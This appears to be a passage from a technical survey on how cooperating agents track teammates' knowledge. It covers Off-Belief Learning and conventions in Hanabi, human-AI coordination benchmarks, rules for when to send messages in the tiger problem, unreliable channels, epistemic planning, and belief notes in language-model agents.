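Pairing agents trained from different random seeds is an easier substitute for pairing agents built by different teams. Wolski and colleagues tested this substitute by varying the code-level details of one algorithm, Other-Play, in the cooperative card game Yokai. They kept the 11 of 22 versions that learned to play competently. Agents from the same version averaged 4.89 with one another, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85. These results support using the substitute in Yokai when teams use the same algorithm, but they don't apply to partners who learned to play some other way.

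### Off-Belief Learning

Off-Belief Learning removes the guess about the teammate's policy. Hu, Lerer and colleagues train an agent to interpret all past actions as if a fixed policy $\pi_0$ had chosen them, while it assumes that everyone will follow the policy it is learning, $\pi_1$, from now on:

$$Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(a \mid \tau^i) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}(\tau^i)}\big[R(s, a) + V^{\pi_1}(\tau')\big]$$

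Here $\tau^i$ is the agent's own history, $\tau$ is a full history that fits it, $\mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}$ is the belief that would be correct if everyone had played $\pi_0$, and $\tau'$ is the full history after action $a$.

The simplest choice for $\pi_0$ is a policy that ignores private information, such as random play. The belief it produces weights each history by the probability of the teammates' actions:

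$$\mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}(\tau \mid \tau^i) = \frac{P(\tau)\prod_t P(o_t^i \mid \tau)\,\pi_0(a_t \mid \tau_t^{-i})}{\sum_{\tau'} P(\tau')\prod_t P(o_t^i \mid \tau')\,\pi_0(a_t \mid \tau_t'^{-i})}$$

The superscript $-i$ marks the teammate's history. If $\pi_0$ gives an action the same probability whatever the teammate has seen, that factor is identical in every term, and it cancels. What remains is the grounded belief:

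$$\mathcal{B}_G(\tau \mid \tau^i) = \frac{P(\tau)\prod_t P(o_t^i \mid \tau)}{\sum_{\tau'} P(\tau')\prod_t P(o_t^i \mid \tau')}$$

In the three-colour example, if a teammate hints half the time regardless of the card, the belief update multiplies all three probabilities by 0.5, and rescaling returns the original values. A hint with literal content still gives information, because the rules make $P(o_t^i \mid \tau)$ zero for every card the hint excludes.

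The main theorem rests on this cancellation. Training against any $\pi_0$ that depends only on public information yields an optimal grounded policy, in the limit where the agent always takes its highest-valued action. Such a policy is the best available to agents that infer nothing from each other's choices and expect each other to infer nothing in future.

Random play in Hanabi almost meets the condition. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) points out that a hint must touch at least one card, so the number of legal hints depends on the hand. A hand with five colours and five ranks allows ten hints, and a hand with two of each allows four. With five possible plays and five discards, a random player gives any particular legal hint with probability 1/20 for the first hand and 1/14 for the second. A hint from a random player is therefore slight evidence of a less varied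 hand. In simulations with such a hinter, Fukushima and colleagues found that this changed the predicted failure rate of plays by about half a percentage point at most.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues illustrate the method with a small game. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog. She can switch a light bulb on, leave it off, end the game for 1 point, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet too. Bob can then guess the pet, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or stop for half a point.

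Agents trained by self-play use the bulb as a code. In half of the runs they learn "on means dog" and in the other half the reverse, so pairs from different runs score 10 or −10 about equally often. Under Off-Belief Learning, Bob treats the bulb as random. Guessing would then earn him 0 on average, so he stops, which makes using the bulb worth 0.5 to Alice. Removing the barrier loses 5 points but lets Bob guess correctly for 10, a net gain of 5, so Alice learns to remove it in every run.

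An older approach, the cognitive hierarchy, trains each level as the best reply to the level below. An agent at the first level assumes that Bob plays randomly in the future as well as in the past. Alice therefore values removing the barrier at −5 + (0.5 + 10 − 10)/3 = −4.83 and ends the game for 1 point instead. She can't learn to inform a partner who she expects won't use the information. Off-Belief Learning assumes random play only in the past, so its agents can learn to share facts even though they ignore hidden meanings.

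In ordinary self-play, the policy and the meanings of actions depend on each other, so separate training runs can reach different self-consistent answers. Here $\pi_0$ fixes the meaning of past actions before training starts, so the value of a move depends only on the values of later moves, and working backwards from the end of the game gives a single answer. The proof assumes that players move one at a time. If two players must press the same one of two buttons simultaneously, neither has a past action to interpret, and separate runs can again reach different answers. Hu, Lerer and colleagues suggest putting simultaneous moves in a fixed order, without revealing them early, though the choice of order can change the result.

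Computing all this exactly is impossible in Hanabi, so the program learns a belief network from games between random players. At each training step it samples a hand from that network, plays the agent's move and the partner's reply in an imaginary copy of the game with that hand, and learns from the result. Giving an ordinary agent the grounded belief as an extra input would not work, because the agents would still develop conventions on top of it, as the recurrent agents in the previous sections did with their card counts. After training, the agent no longer needs the belief network and plays from a recurrent hidden state. Its tracking during play is therefore implicit, although an explicit belief determined what it learned.

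### Adding conventions one level at a time

Hu, Lerer and colleagues repeat the procedure to recover some of the information in teammates' choices. A level 1 agent interprets past actions as random, a level 2 agent interprets them as if a level 1 agent had chosen them, and so on.

The red hint from the first section shows how a hint gains meaning at each level. Its literal content gave a 0.3 probability that the card was playable. Suppose a level-1 agent, which hints to share useful facts, would give this hint half the time when the card is playable and a quarter of the time when it isn't. A level-2 agent then raises the probability to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.175) = 0.46. A level-2 hinter knows its partner will draw this conclusion, so it can be more selective. If it gives the hint 90% of the time for a playable card and 10% of the time otherwise, a level-3 agent raises the probability to 0.79.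 Each level's convention is derived from the level below, so separate runs should produce the same conventions.

The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi over five training runs per method (twelve for the Simplified Action Decoder). Clone Bot imitates human players from an online board-game site. Rank Bot and Colour Bot are Other-Play agents that signal mainly with ranks and colours, respectively.

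| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With Clone Bot | With Rank Bot | With Colour Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 | 7.29 | 0.18 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 | 22.81 | 4.05 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 | 10.83 | 13.21 |
| Level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 | 15.99 | 18.74 |
| Level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 | 15.61 | 20.68 |
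| Level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 |

Level 1 earns almost 21 points with no conventions, and separately trained copies lose almost nothing when paired with each other. Level 1 knows both the colour and rank of more than 60% of the cards it plays. The largest gain comes from the second level. After that, scores with Colour Bot keep rising while those with Rank Bot fall. (Other-Play's 22.81 with Rank Bot is not a fair comparison, because Rank Bot is one of the Other-Play runs.) In three-player games, level 4 reached 23.02 in cross-play, against 17.36 for Other-Play, but level 2 did best with Clone Bot. In the light-bulb game, the higher levels began to differ between runs, because some situations are rare and each level amplifies the errors of the one before.

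### One belief model for many teammates

Muglich and colleagues work on the belief model and leave the policies unchanged. They trained a single transformer to predict a player's hidden cards from games played by six or twelve policies, then tested it on games played by a policy it had never seen. The policies came from two pools, one of thirteen Simplified Action Decoder agents, whose conventions clash badly, and one of twelve Other-Play agents. On the unseen policy, the model was nearly as accurate as one trained on that policy, and much more accurate than a grounded belief.

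They then used the belief in two ways. One was to train a best response, an agent that learns to play well with a fixed pool of six partners, with the belief model's hidden state as an extra input. The other was to add search during play, with hands sampled from the belief and rollouts with randomly chosen partners from the pool. The scores are averages with the held-out partners:

| Held-out partners | Belief trained on | Best response alone | With the belief model | With the belief model and search |
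|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | Simplified Action Decoder | 10.29 | 12.36 | 12.47 |
| Other-Play | Other-Play | 17.49 | 18.30 | 18.41 |
| Other-Play | Simplified Action Decoder | 17.49 | 18.11 | 18.99 |

The standard errors are about one point, and the gain from the belief model was clearly significant only in the first row. The third row is more interesting because the belief model had not been trained on Other-Play agents.

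In the first row, the team still scored only about half the maximum, even though the agent's belief was accurate. This is probably because the belief model helps the agent understand its partner, but the partner keeps its own conventions and continues to misread the agent's hints. The best response can learn to send signals that its six training partners understand but a seventh may not.

### Human-like and human partners

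In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built a standard test with human-like partners. They trained networks to imitate 101,096 two-player games from the site hanab.live, then improved them by reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the imitated style. These proxies average 22.76 when they play with each other. Researchers can't download the proxies and can play only 1,000 test games with them through an online service, which makes it hard to train against the test.

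| Agent, two players | Mean score with the proxies | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to a clone of 1,858 public human games | 19.41 | 20 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Self-play (IPPO) | 10.16 | 14 |
| The clone itself | 2.12 | 0 |

Off-Belief Learning came first without any human data, but a later comparison raises doubts about what makes an agent play well with people. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) tested agents with the same proxies and with Will-Hanabi, a community-written program that follows a published set of human conventions. Some of their agents are programs that a language model wrote and refined before the games, with or without a text description of those conventions. These programs play without calling the model.

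| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play between runs | With human proxies | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| IPPO with a strong bonus for varied play | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, no conventions given | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, conventions given | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
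| Hybrid, guided by a GPT-6 Astra program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The method in the second row has almost no cross-play gap but does worse with the human proxies than plain self-play. So separate runs can agree on conventions that people don't use. Off-Belief Learning's conventions work much better with the proxies but fail with Will-Hanabi.

Chirra and colleagues suspect that the written programs score lower in self-play because belief updates that depend on a long history are hard to code. Their hybrid is a recurrent network trained by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the program's moves. The network gets its conventions from the program and handles the belief tracking itself. The hybrid scored best with both kinds of unfamiliar partner, and its score with Will-Hanabi was higher than the 21.05 that Will-Hanabi gets when paired with itself.

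Real players vary more than any proxy. In 2022, Hu and colleagues had 56 volunteers of all skill levels each play with a human expert and with two AI agents. The volunteers averaged 14.54 with the experts and 17.18 with the stronger agent, a difference of only about 1.4 standard errors. That agent is a regularised best response to a model of human play, and it also searches with a learned belief. Expert volunteers scored higher with a human expert (23.14) than with the agent (19.29), probably because experts share a few well-known sets of conventions. The researchers lacked the resources to test the agent's parts separately, so the contribution of the learned belief is unknown.

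### The price of grounded play

In the Off-Belief Learning results, the level 1 agent, which ignores conventions, scored 3.18 points less than the level 4 agent in self-play and 3.2 points less when paired with Clone Bot, a human-like partner. A partner who uses conventions keeps sending signals that the level 1 agent discards.

Fukushima and colleagues measure the same thing play by play. For each card played, they compute the exact probability that it will fail, given only the hints and the visible cards. The convention gap is the average of these probabilities minus the actual failure rate. In 425 games from hanab.live, human pairs failed 26.2 percentage points less often than this literal information predicted. The cards they played failed 5.3% of the time, whereas the safest cards according to the literal information would have failed 15.6% of the time. The sample leaves out unfinished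 games and comes from a site whose community publishes its conventions, so casual players would probably show a smaller gap.

For Off-Belief Learning agents, the measure rises from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5. The literal risk of the cards they play also rises, from 7.8% to 24.1%, but their failure rate falls from about 6.2% to 2.4%.

People have the opposite problem when they read meaning into hints that have none. In games with three older AI partners, human players took similar risks with each, between 38% and 41% judging by the hints' literal content alone. They failed on 14.4% of plays with a partner that chose its hints by reasoning about intent, and on 34.4% with one that didn't.

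### How the two kinds of tracking fail

A designer can detect when an explicit belief is mistaken. Before each of the teammate's moves, the belief and the assumed policy together give a probability for that move. If the teammate keeps making moves that were given low probabilities, the assumed policy is wrong, and the designer can see in the log when the problem began.

The designer can also soften the belief by mixing in some of the grounded belief. Mixing in 1%, as the Bayesian Action Decoder does, restores green to a probability of 0.002 after the misleading hint. That hardly changes what agent 2 does next, but if a later hint rules out red and blue, the belief moves to green instead of collapsing. An equal mixture gives red 0.5625, blue 0.3375 and green 0.1, which cuts the expected gain from playing the card from 0.375 points to about 0.19.

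A more informative remedy is to keep a belief about the teammate's policy as well as the card. Suppose agent 2 assigns probability 0.8 to the red-or-blue rule and 0.2 to a teammate that always hints. After one hint, the probability that the card is green is 0.048, and the probability that the teammate always hints rises to 0.24. If agent 2 never sees the cards, ten hints on ten different cards raise that probability only to 0.70. A single hinted card that proves to be green rules out the red-or-blue rule. Playing or discarding a card reveals it, so an agent that tracks policies learns much faster from seeing the cards than from counting hints.

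An implicit tracker has no such number to log or adjust. If a teammate's move means something new, the recurrent network still updates its hidden state as though the old meaning applied, and the designer sees a lower score. The average score can also be misleading. With the human proxies, Other-Play had a median score of 19 but a mean of 13.91, which suggests that many games went well and many others ended at zero. A probe might locate the error in test games where the true cards are known, but the designer would still have no number to adjust. The remedy is more training, with different partners or a different input.

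Agents trained with Off-Belief Learning can't agree on a new convention in the middle of a game, which some layouts of the redesigned Overcooked require. In the wider of its two test-time layouts, self-play agents have average scores of 194 with their training partners and −30 with separately trained ones. The programs that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote for Chirra and colleagues averaged 231 and 218. Some of these programs check whether a partner is following an established convention and switch to a new one if it isn't. A designer can find the lines of code that do this.

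## Deciding when to send a message

A message can replace inference with common information. If agent 1 tells agent 2 "I heard the tiger on the left", agent 2 doesn't need to know agent 1's policy to learn what agent 1 heard. *Decentralized Planning under Uncertainty for Teams of Communicating Agents* (Spaan, Gordon and Vlassis, 2006) describes the extreme case, where messages are reliable and use no resources, so the team can plan as if it were a single agent. Real messages use bandwidth, energy, time or a turn, so a designer needs a rule for deciding which ones to send.

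The usual rule is to send a message when the expected gain exceeds the cost $c$:

$$\mathbb{E}_m\big[\max_a Q(b_m, a)\big] - \max_a Q(b, a) \;>\; c$$

Here $b$ is the belief based on common information, $b_m$ is the belief after message $m$ adds to that information, and $Q$ is the expected reward of a joint plan $a$. The left side can't be negative, because the team can always ignore what it hears. It is zero if the team would act the same way whatever the message.

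The rule assumes that the agents agree on what the messages mean. Designers usually fix the meanings in advance, but Spaan and colleagues let the planner choose them. In one of their examples, two agents must meet at one of two places. Meeting at one earns a reward, and meeting at the other brings an equal penalty. An agent can find out which is which only by visiting a third place, which also carries a penalty. If the penalty for sending a message is smaller than the penalty for a visit, one agent can visit the third place and tell the other what it learned. No one defines a signal for "left", so the agents have to settle on one while planning. Such signals have the same weakness as the conventions in the previous section.

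### What an exchange is worth in the tiger problem

Suppose both agents have listened once and have one decision left. Without messages, the best they can do is listen again, for a reward of −2. If they swap sounds first, there are two cases:

- With probability 0.745 the sounds match. Both agents then give the same door a 0.970 chance of hiding the tiger, and they open the other one together. Using the payoffs that Nair and colleagues published, this earns 0.970 × 20 − 0.030 × 50 = 17.89 on average.
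- With probability 0.255 the sounds differ. The odds are even again, so both agents listen and earn −2.

The expected reward is 0.745 × 17.89 − 0.255 × 2 = 12.8, so the exchange is worth about 14.8 points.

Most of that value comes from the first message. If only agent 1 speaks, both agents can open the door away from the sound it heard, which earns 9.5. A reply from agent 2 adds the remaining 3.3, but it matters only if agent 2 heard a sound from the other side, because opening a door together would then earn −15 on average, compared with −2 for listening. The agents can therefore agree that agent 2 will reply only if its sound was different. Agent 1 can then infer from silence that the sounds matched, and the team gets the full 12.8 with an average of 1.255 messages instead of two.

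The value of a message also depends on how many decisions remain. With two decisions left after the first listen, the expected rewards are:

| When the agents exchange sounds | Expected reward over the two decisions |
|---|---|
| Never | 7.2 |
| Now, but not later | 10.8 |
| Just before the second decision, sharing everything heard so far | 15.0 |
| Both times | 15.0 |

If the agents can exchange everything before the second decision, exchanging sounds now adds nothing, because they should listen again even if their first sounds matched. A second pair of sounds makes opening the door safer. Agents can therefore wait to share private observations until doing so would change an action, provided that a later message can include them.

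### Speaking when it would change the team's action

*Reasoning About Joint Beliefs for Execution-Time Communication Decisions* (Roth, Simmons and Veloso, 2005) turned this idea into an algorithm. A planner first solves the task as if sending messages carried no penalty, producing a policy that maps the team's combined belief to a joint action. During play, the agents use this policy while sending as few messages as they can.

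In *Execution-Time Communication Decisions for Coordination of Multi-Agent Teams* (Roth, 2007), each agent keeps a list of every joint belief the team could hold, with a probability for each, given only the shared information. It then chooses the joint action with the highest average value over the list. Because each agent ignores its own unshared observations when choosing, they all choose the same joint action and none of them has to guess what the others did.

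A single average belief would take less memory than the list of possible joint beliefs but could lead to bad choices. Suppose the team should take joint action A when the probability of some state is below 0.25 or above 0.75, and B otherwise. If the possible joint beliefs are 0.1 and 0.9, A is right in both cases, but a team using their average, 0.5, would choose B.

To decide whether to speak, an agent copies the list of joint beliefs and deletes those that contradict its own observations. The team would have this shortened list after hearing from the agent. The agent uses the shortened list to value both the team's current choice and the best joint action, because that list reflects everything the agent knows. If the best action's value is higher by more than the penalty for sending a message, the agent broadcasts all the observations it has not yet shared.

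In Roth's version of the tiger problem, each sound is correct with probability 0.7 and the game has no fixed end. After one listen, an agent that heard left still finds that listening is best, so it stays silent. If it hears left again, opening the right-hand door is worth 34.2 and listening 32.8, so it speaks if a message costs less than about 1.5 points. What happens next depends on the partner:

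- If it heard one sound from each side, it has nothing to add, and both agents open the right-hand door.
- If it heard right twice, it replies. The evidence then cancels out, and both agents listen again.

Over 20,000 games of six steps, Roth compared this rule with sharing every observation and with having each agent speak at random with probability 0.2 per step. In the three-agent game, each sound was correct with probability 0.65.

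| Agents | When they speak | Average reward | Messages per game | Observations sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Every step | 7.14 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Two | Joint-belief rule | 5.31 | 1.77 | 5.13 |
| Two | At random | −2.18 | 2.31 | 5.12 |
| Three | Every step | −3.00 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Three | Joint-belief rule | −4.93 | 1.78 | 5.01 |
| Three | At random | −7.07 | 2.83 | 6.69 |

The random team sent as many observations as the team using the rule, so the difference in reward comes from the timing. Compared with sharing everything in the two-agent game, the team using the rule earns 1.83 fewer points and sends 8.2 fewer messages. The rewards in the table don't include a penalty for messages. Ignoring discounting, the rule is better than sharing everything if that penalty is more than about 0.22 points per message.

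The rule loses those 1.83 points because each agent judges its own message in isolation. If both agents hear left on the first step, a team that shares everything can open a door at once. Under the rule, both agents stay silent because neither sound alone would change the joint action, and the team loses reward by listening again. Roth's agents also learn nothing from silence. An agent that had heard left twice would have sent a message, so its silence rules that case out, but the algorithm still treats that case as possible. Roth lists interpreting silence as future work.

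The list also grows quickly, as occupancy states do, reaching 4,096 entries after six steps without a message. Messages shorten the list, and Roth's alternative is to keep a fixed number of samples.

*Reward Shaping for Valuing Communications During Multi-Agent Coordination* (2009) instead builds the value of coordination into the planner's reward estimates. On the tiger problem, the paper reports up to 30% fewer messages and 30% better performance than the best earlier method.

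An agent can also send only some of its observations. In *What to Communicate*, Roth, Simmons and Veloso (2006) study which ones to send when communication capacity is limited. In one method, from Roth's thesis, the agent builds the message by repeatedly adding the observation that most strengthens the case for changing the joint action.

In *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions*, Asmar and Kochenderfer (2024) have each agent suggest a joint action instead of sending its observations. Its teammates then discard the beliefs that would not have led to that suggestion. They report performance close to that of a team that shares everything. The tiger problem shows why this can work. Suppose each agent listens twice and suggests opening a door only when its two sounds match. The three possible suggestions (open left, open right, listen) then distinguish two sounds from the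 left, two from the right, and one from each side. The order of two different sounds is lost, but it carries no information about where the tiger is. The receiver has to know how its partner chooses suggestions, so the method still depends to some extent on the partner's policy.

### Robots that plan from different data

Roth's agents stay coordinated by ignoring data they haven't shared. Robots often can't do this, because the unshared data may be most of what they know. But robots that plan from different data can choose different plans. *Action-Consistent Decentralized Belief Space Planning with Inconsistent Beliefs and Limited Data Sharing* (2024) describes how the team may then carry out parts of two incompatible plans, a combination that neither robot would have chosen.

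Robots that agree on a plan may still be making a mistake. In *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs*, Moshe Rafaeli Shimron and Vadim Indelman give the example of two robots looking for fires. Each has just checked its own cell and found it empty, but hasn't told the other. Each is confident about its own cell and unsure about the other's, so both choose the same plan, to swap places. If they had pooled their data, they would have known both cells were empty and gone to check a third.

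The paper therefore separates two goals. The robots should choose the same joint action, and it should be the one they would choose with all their data combined. The method for two robots has three parts:

1. **Estimate the best joint action.** Each robot considers every set of observations its partner might have and not have shared. For each one, it works out the best joint action given all the data. This gives a probability for each joint action being the best. If the highest probability is above a threshold $1-\epsilon$, the robot selects that action, and otherwise it asks for communication.
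2. **Check that the partner will agree.** The robot repeats the calculation from its partner's side, where its own unshared data are also unknown.
3. **Decide whether to share data anyway.** The robots may have settled on the best action and still gain from pooling their data before carrying it out.

If one joint action has probability 1 in the first step, it is certainly the best, because the true data are among the cases the robot considered.

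The tiger problem shows why the second step is necessary. After one listen, with one decision left, an agent that heard the tiger on the left gives a probability of 0.745 to "both open the right-hand door" and 0.255 to "both listen". With $\epsilon = 0.3$ the threshold is 0.7, so it selects the right-hand door. A partner that heard the tiger on the right likewise selects the left-hand door. Without the second step, each agent opens the door opposite the sound it heard, which is the plan worth −12.2 in the first section. With a stricter threshold, such as $\epsilon = 0.1$, both agents would ask to communicate and earn the 12.8 calculated above, minus the cost of the messages.

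The method outperformed earlier algorithms in simulations. However, its optimality guarantee is only relative to a team that shares all its data but follows a fixed sequence of actions, regardless of what it observes. The number of cases to consider also grows exponentially with the time since the robots last shared data.

### Messages that may not arrive

All the calculations above assume that messages arrive. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses proved in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990) that no number of messages over an unreliable channel can make a fact common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

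The standard illustration has two generals who will win only if they attack together, and whose messengers may be captured. Suppose they have a procedure that guarantees neither attacks alone, and that in some case both attack after exchanging several messages. The general who sent the last message can't tell whether it arrived, so he would attack even if it had been lost. The guarantee requires the other general to attack in that case too, so the last message was unnecessary. The same argument removes the message before it, and so on, until the generals attack without having received any messages. A procedure with this guarantee therefore can't make the attack depend on messages getting through.

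Most teams don't need a guarantee that strong. Suppose agent 1 in the tiger problem sends its sound and opens the door away from it, and agent 2 opens the same door if the message arrives and listens if it doesn't. The team earns 9.5 if the message arrives and −7.5 if agent 1 opens the door alone. If the channel loses a fraction $q$ of messages, the average is

$$9.5\,(1-q) - 7.5\,q = 9.5 - 17q$$

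This is better than the −2 from listening as long as $q$ is below 0.68, so agent 1 needs to be only about 32% sure that its partner received the message. The required confidence depends on the penalty for acting alone. If the penalty for opening the tiger's door alone were 1,000 points instead of 101, agent 1 would need to be about 92% sure.

Waiting for an acknowledgement doesn't help here. Suppose agent 1 opens the door only after agent 2 confirms, and the channel loses one message in ten. If the confirmation gets lost, agent 2 opens the door alone, so the acknowledgement only moves the uncertainty from one agent to the other. The average falls from 7.8 to 6.8. Sending the original message twice instead raises it to 9.3, if losses are independent. A sender can still use acknowledgements to decide when to repeat a message, if there is time.

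Rules that give silence a meaning are more fragile. In the agreement where agent 2 replies only if its sound differs, agent 1 mistakes a lost reply for a match. It then opens a door alone, with even odds of choosing the right one, while agent 2 listens, which earns −46 on average. Roth's algorithm has a similar weakness because a sender shortens its list of joint beliefs as soon as it broadcasts. If the message is lost, the partner's list stays long, and the two agents can choose different joint actions while each assumes they agree. A designer could reduce this risk by having agents resend each observation until their partners confirm it.

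Delays cause a milder problem. If every message arrives within a known time limit, the agents can be sure that everyone will know the message within that limit, but not that they will act at the same instant. Halpern and Moses define a weaker form of common knowledge for this case, which is enough for tasks such as meeting at a place, where one agent can wait for the other.

### Actions that do the work of messages

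An agent can also inform its teammates through its actions. Seuken and Zilberstein prove that models with separate messages are no more expressive than models without them, and that both have the same worst-case complexity. A message is an action that carries a penalty and changes only what others observe. In Hanabi, a hint is both a message and an action because it uses a turn, so the player gives up whatever their next best move would have achieved.

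Epistemic planning is a branch of AI planning that uses logic to represent what agents know about the world and about one another's knowledge. It describes a situation as a set of possible worlds and links the worlds that each agent can't tell apart. Suppose agent 1 looks inside a closed box while agent 2 watches. Agent 1 can now tell the world where the box is full from the one where it is empty. Agent 2 still can't, but agent 1 knows in both worlds whether the box is full, so agent 2 knows that agent 1 knows.

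Bolander, Engesser and colleagues (2018), in *Better Eager Than Lazy*, use this representation to let agents coordinate without agreeing on a plan or exchanging messages. When planning a teammate's future step, an agent takes the teammate's perspective by considering all the worlds the teammate couldn't tell apart at that point. The step can be part of the plan only if, in all of those worlds, the teammate would know that it can take the step and that the plan will succeed from there. An agent can therefore rely on a teammate's step without knowing exactly what it will be.

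In one example, two robots are in a corridor with a side space where one can pull in to let the other pass. Each knows its own destination but not the other's. A robot can plan to pull in and wait, because the other robot knows its own destination and can continue from there.

These plans guarantee success only if every agent follows the same one. Bolander and colleagues give a case where either of two agents could reach the team's goal with a single action, but each agent's plan is for the other to act. Both plans are correct, but neither agent acts. Bolander and colleagues call such agents lazy because each prefers plans in which someone else does the work.

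Making both agents eager solves that case but can cause trouble in others. Suppose a box may go to either end of a corridor, and one robot can only push it west while the other can only push it east. Two eager robots could push it back and forth forever. A rule set in advance, such as "the robot with the lower number acts first", would prevent both failures, and so would a single message, "I'll do it".

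*Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming to Handle Discrepancies in Agents' Beliefs* (2023) adds such messages for teams of people and robots. Its planner represents which plans each member believes are feasible and what each member believes about the others' beliefs. When these beliefs differ, the robot searches over physical actions and messages. It can adapt its behaviour, explain why a plan will or won't work, announce what it intends to do, or ask a question.

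The guarantees in epistemic planning require certainty, so the approach suits tasks with reliable observations. It would find no plan for the tiger problem, because an agent can't be certain where the tiger is, however many sounds it hears.

*Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2024) uses probabilities instead. The agent has a goal that an observer doesn't know, and its reward depends partly on what the observer comes to believe. The observer assumes that the agent usually makes moves that are good for its goal, and updates its belief by Bayes' rule after each move and message.

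In the maze example, the agent's goal is C, one of five places labelled A to E. Each place has a colour and a shape. The agent can send "green", "blue", "square" or "circle", which carries a penalty, or stay silent. The observer assumes that the agent sends a true message 40% of the time, a false one 10% of the time, and none otherwise. Each place has two true messages and two false ones, so hearing "green" multiplies the odds of any green place over any blue one by four.

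The agent first moves north-east, which is a poor route to B and D, so they become unlikely while A, C and E remain about equally likely. The message "green" then makes E less likely, and "square" makes A less likely. If the moves have completely ruled out B and D, the two messages raise the probability of C from one third to at least two thirds. If the agent had said "green" at the start, D would still have been a candidate, because it is also green. The agent waits until its moves have made D unlikely, so it uses messages only for information that its moves can't convey.

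Messages can also clarify a misleading action. In another example, a robot arm sorts rubbish but sometimes drops items into the wrong bin. An observer who sees a bottle land in the trash can't tell whether the arm slipped or the robot doesn't know that bottles belong in recycling. The robot can clear this up by announcing the bin it intended, and the planner weighs that benefit against the penalty for sending a message.

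Finding the best plan is PSPACE-hard, so Miura and Zilberstein use a tree search that samples possible futures. Instead of trying every combination of move and message, their search chooses the message and the move in separate steps, so it can quickly abandon a bad message, such as "blue" when the goal is green. In tests on 60 random mazes and 30 recycling problems, separating the choices lowered costs more clearly in the recycling problems than in the mazes, and it did worse in only a few cases.

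The model leaves out much of what makes teamwork difficult. The observer sees everything except the agent's goal, and it never acts or replies. The model's assumptions about how the agent chooses moves and messages are also fixed in advance. Miura and Zilberstein did not test the model with people, so it is still unknown whether human observers would interpret the moves and messages as the model's observer does.

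## Tracking teammates' knowledge in language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that sends a language model a text description of its situation, carries out the action in the reply, and repeats. Such agents can message one another in plain English, so they don't have to learn a code first, but they still have to keep track of who knows what. If the prompt holds only a transcript, the model must work out again at every step what each teammate has seen and been told, which is implicit tracking. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) warns that when teams of coding agents rebuild the state of a project from their conversation, they can't reliably detect when their understanding of the program has become wrong.

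A designer can add to the transcript, or replace it, in four ways:

- **Supply a computed belief.** Ordinary code works out what each agent can know and puts the result in the prompt.
- **Let the model keep notes.** The model writes down what it thinks its teammates know, and the program returns the notes on the next turn.
- **Show the partner's state.** The prompt includes where the partner is and what it is doing.
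- **Ask for a prediction.** The model names the partner's next action before choosing its own.

Notes count as explicit tracking because a person can read them, but how the model updates them depends on how it processes the prompt. The last two options give evidence about the partner without recording what the partner knows.

Language-model agents have used written belief states since at least 2023, when Huao Li and colleagues prompted models to produce them in *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models*. Psychologists use "theory of mind" to mean reasoning about what others know and want. Early results were modest. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a GPT-4-turbo agent with separate steps for reasoning about teammates and checking its answers scored about half the maximum in Hanabi.

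Notes can also lose information that a computed belief would keep. *Belief Memory* (2026) observes that agents' memory systems usually store conclusions as settled facts. In the tiger problem, an agent might write "the tiger is on the left" after hearing either one or two sounds from the left, but the best three-step plan opens a door only after two.

### Computed beliefs and self-written notes in Hanabi

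Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, compared a computed belief with self-written notes. They tested 17 models from 2024 and 2025 in teams of two to five copies of the same model, with ten games for each team size, and used three kinds of prompt:

- The minimal prompt contains the visible cards, the tokens, the discards, and what hints have directly revealed about each hand.
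- The engine prompt adds a list of the colours and ranks each card could still have, which the game software computes from the hints. It also adds strategy advice and asks the model to calculate probabilities step by step.
- The notes prompt leaves out those lists and everything about what teammates know. The model writes its own estimate of what each teammate knows, and on its next turn it gets back that estimate along with its previous game state, move ratings, action and reasoning.

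Four strong models played with both the engine prompt and the notes prompt. Keeping their own notes lowered their scores by an average of 2.7 points out of 25: about 1.2 for o3, 2.1 for Grok-3-mini, and 3.7 each for o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ramesh and colleagues call the notes condition implicit deduction, but the notes are as readable as the engine's lists, so the comparison is between two ways of updating an explicit record. It is also confounded, because the notes prompt omits what hints have directly shown about teammates' hands and requires the model to keep track of how cards shift position after a play or a discard.

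The notes were often wrong. Ramesh and colleagues had o4-mini compare them with the engine's lists in five-player games. Grok-3-mini's notes scored 0.459 overall and o4-mini's scored 0.252, out of a maximum of 1. Grok-3-mini also lost fewer points when it had to rely on its notes. This is consistent with bad notes leading to bad moves, but two models are too few to establish a pattern, and o4-mini was judging its own notes as well as Grok-3-mini's.

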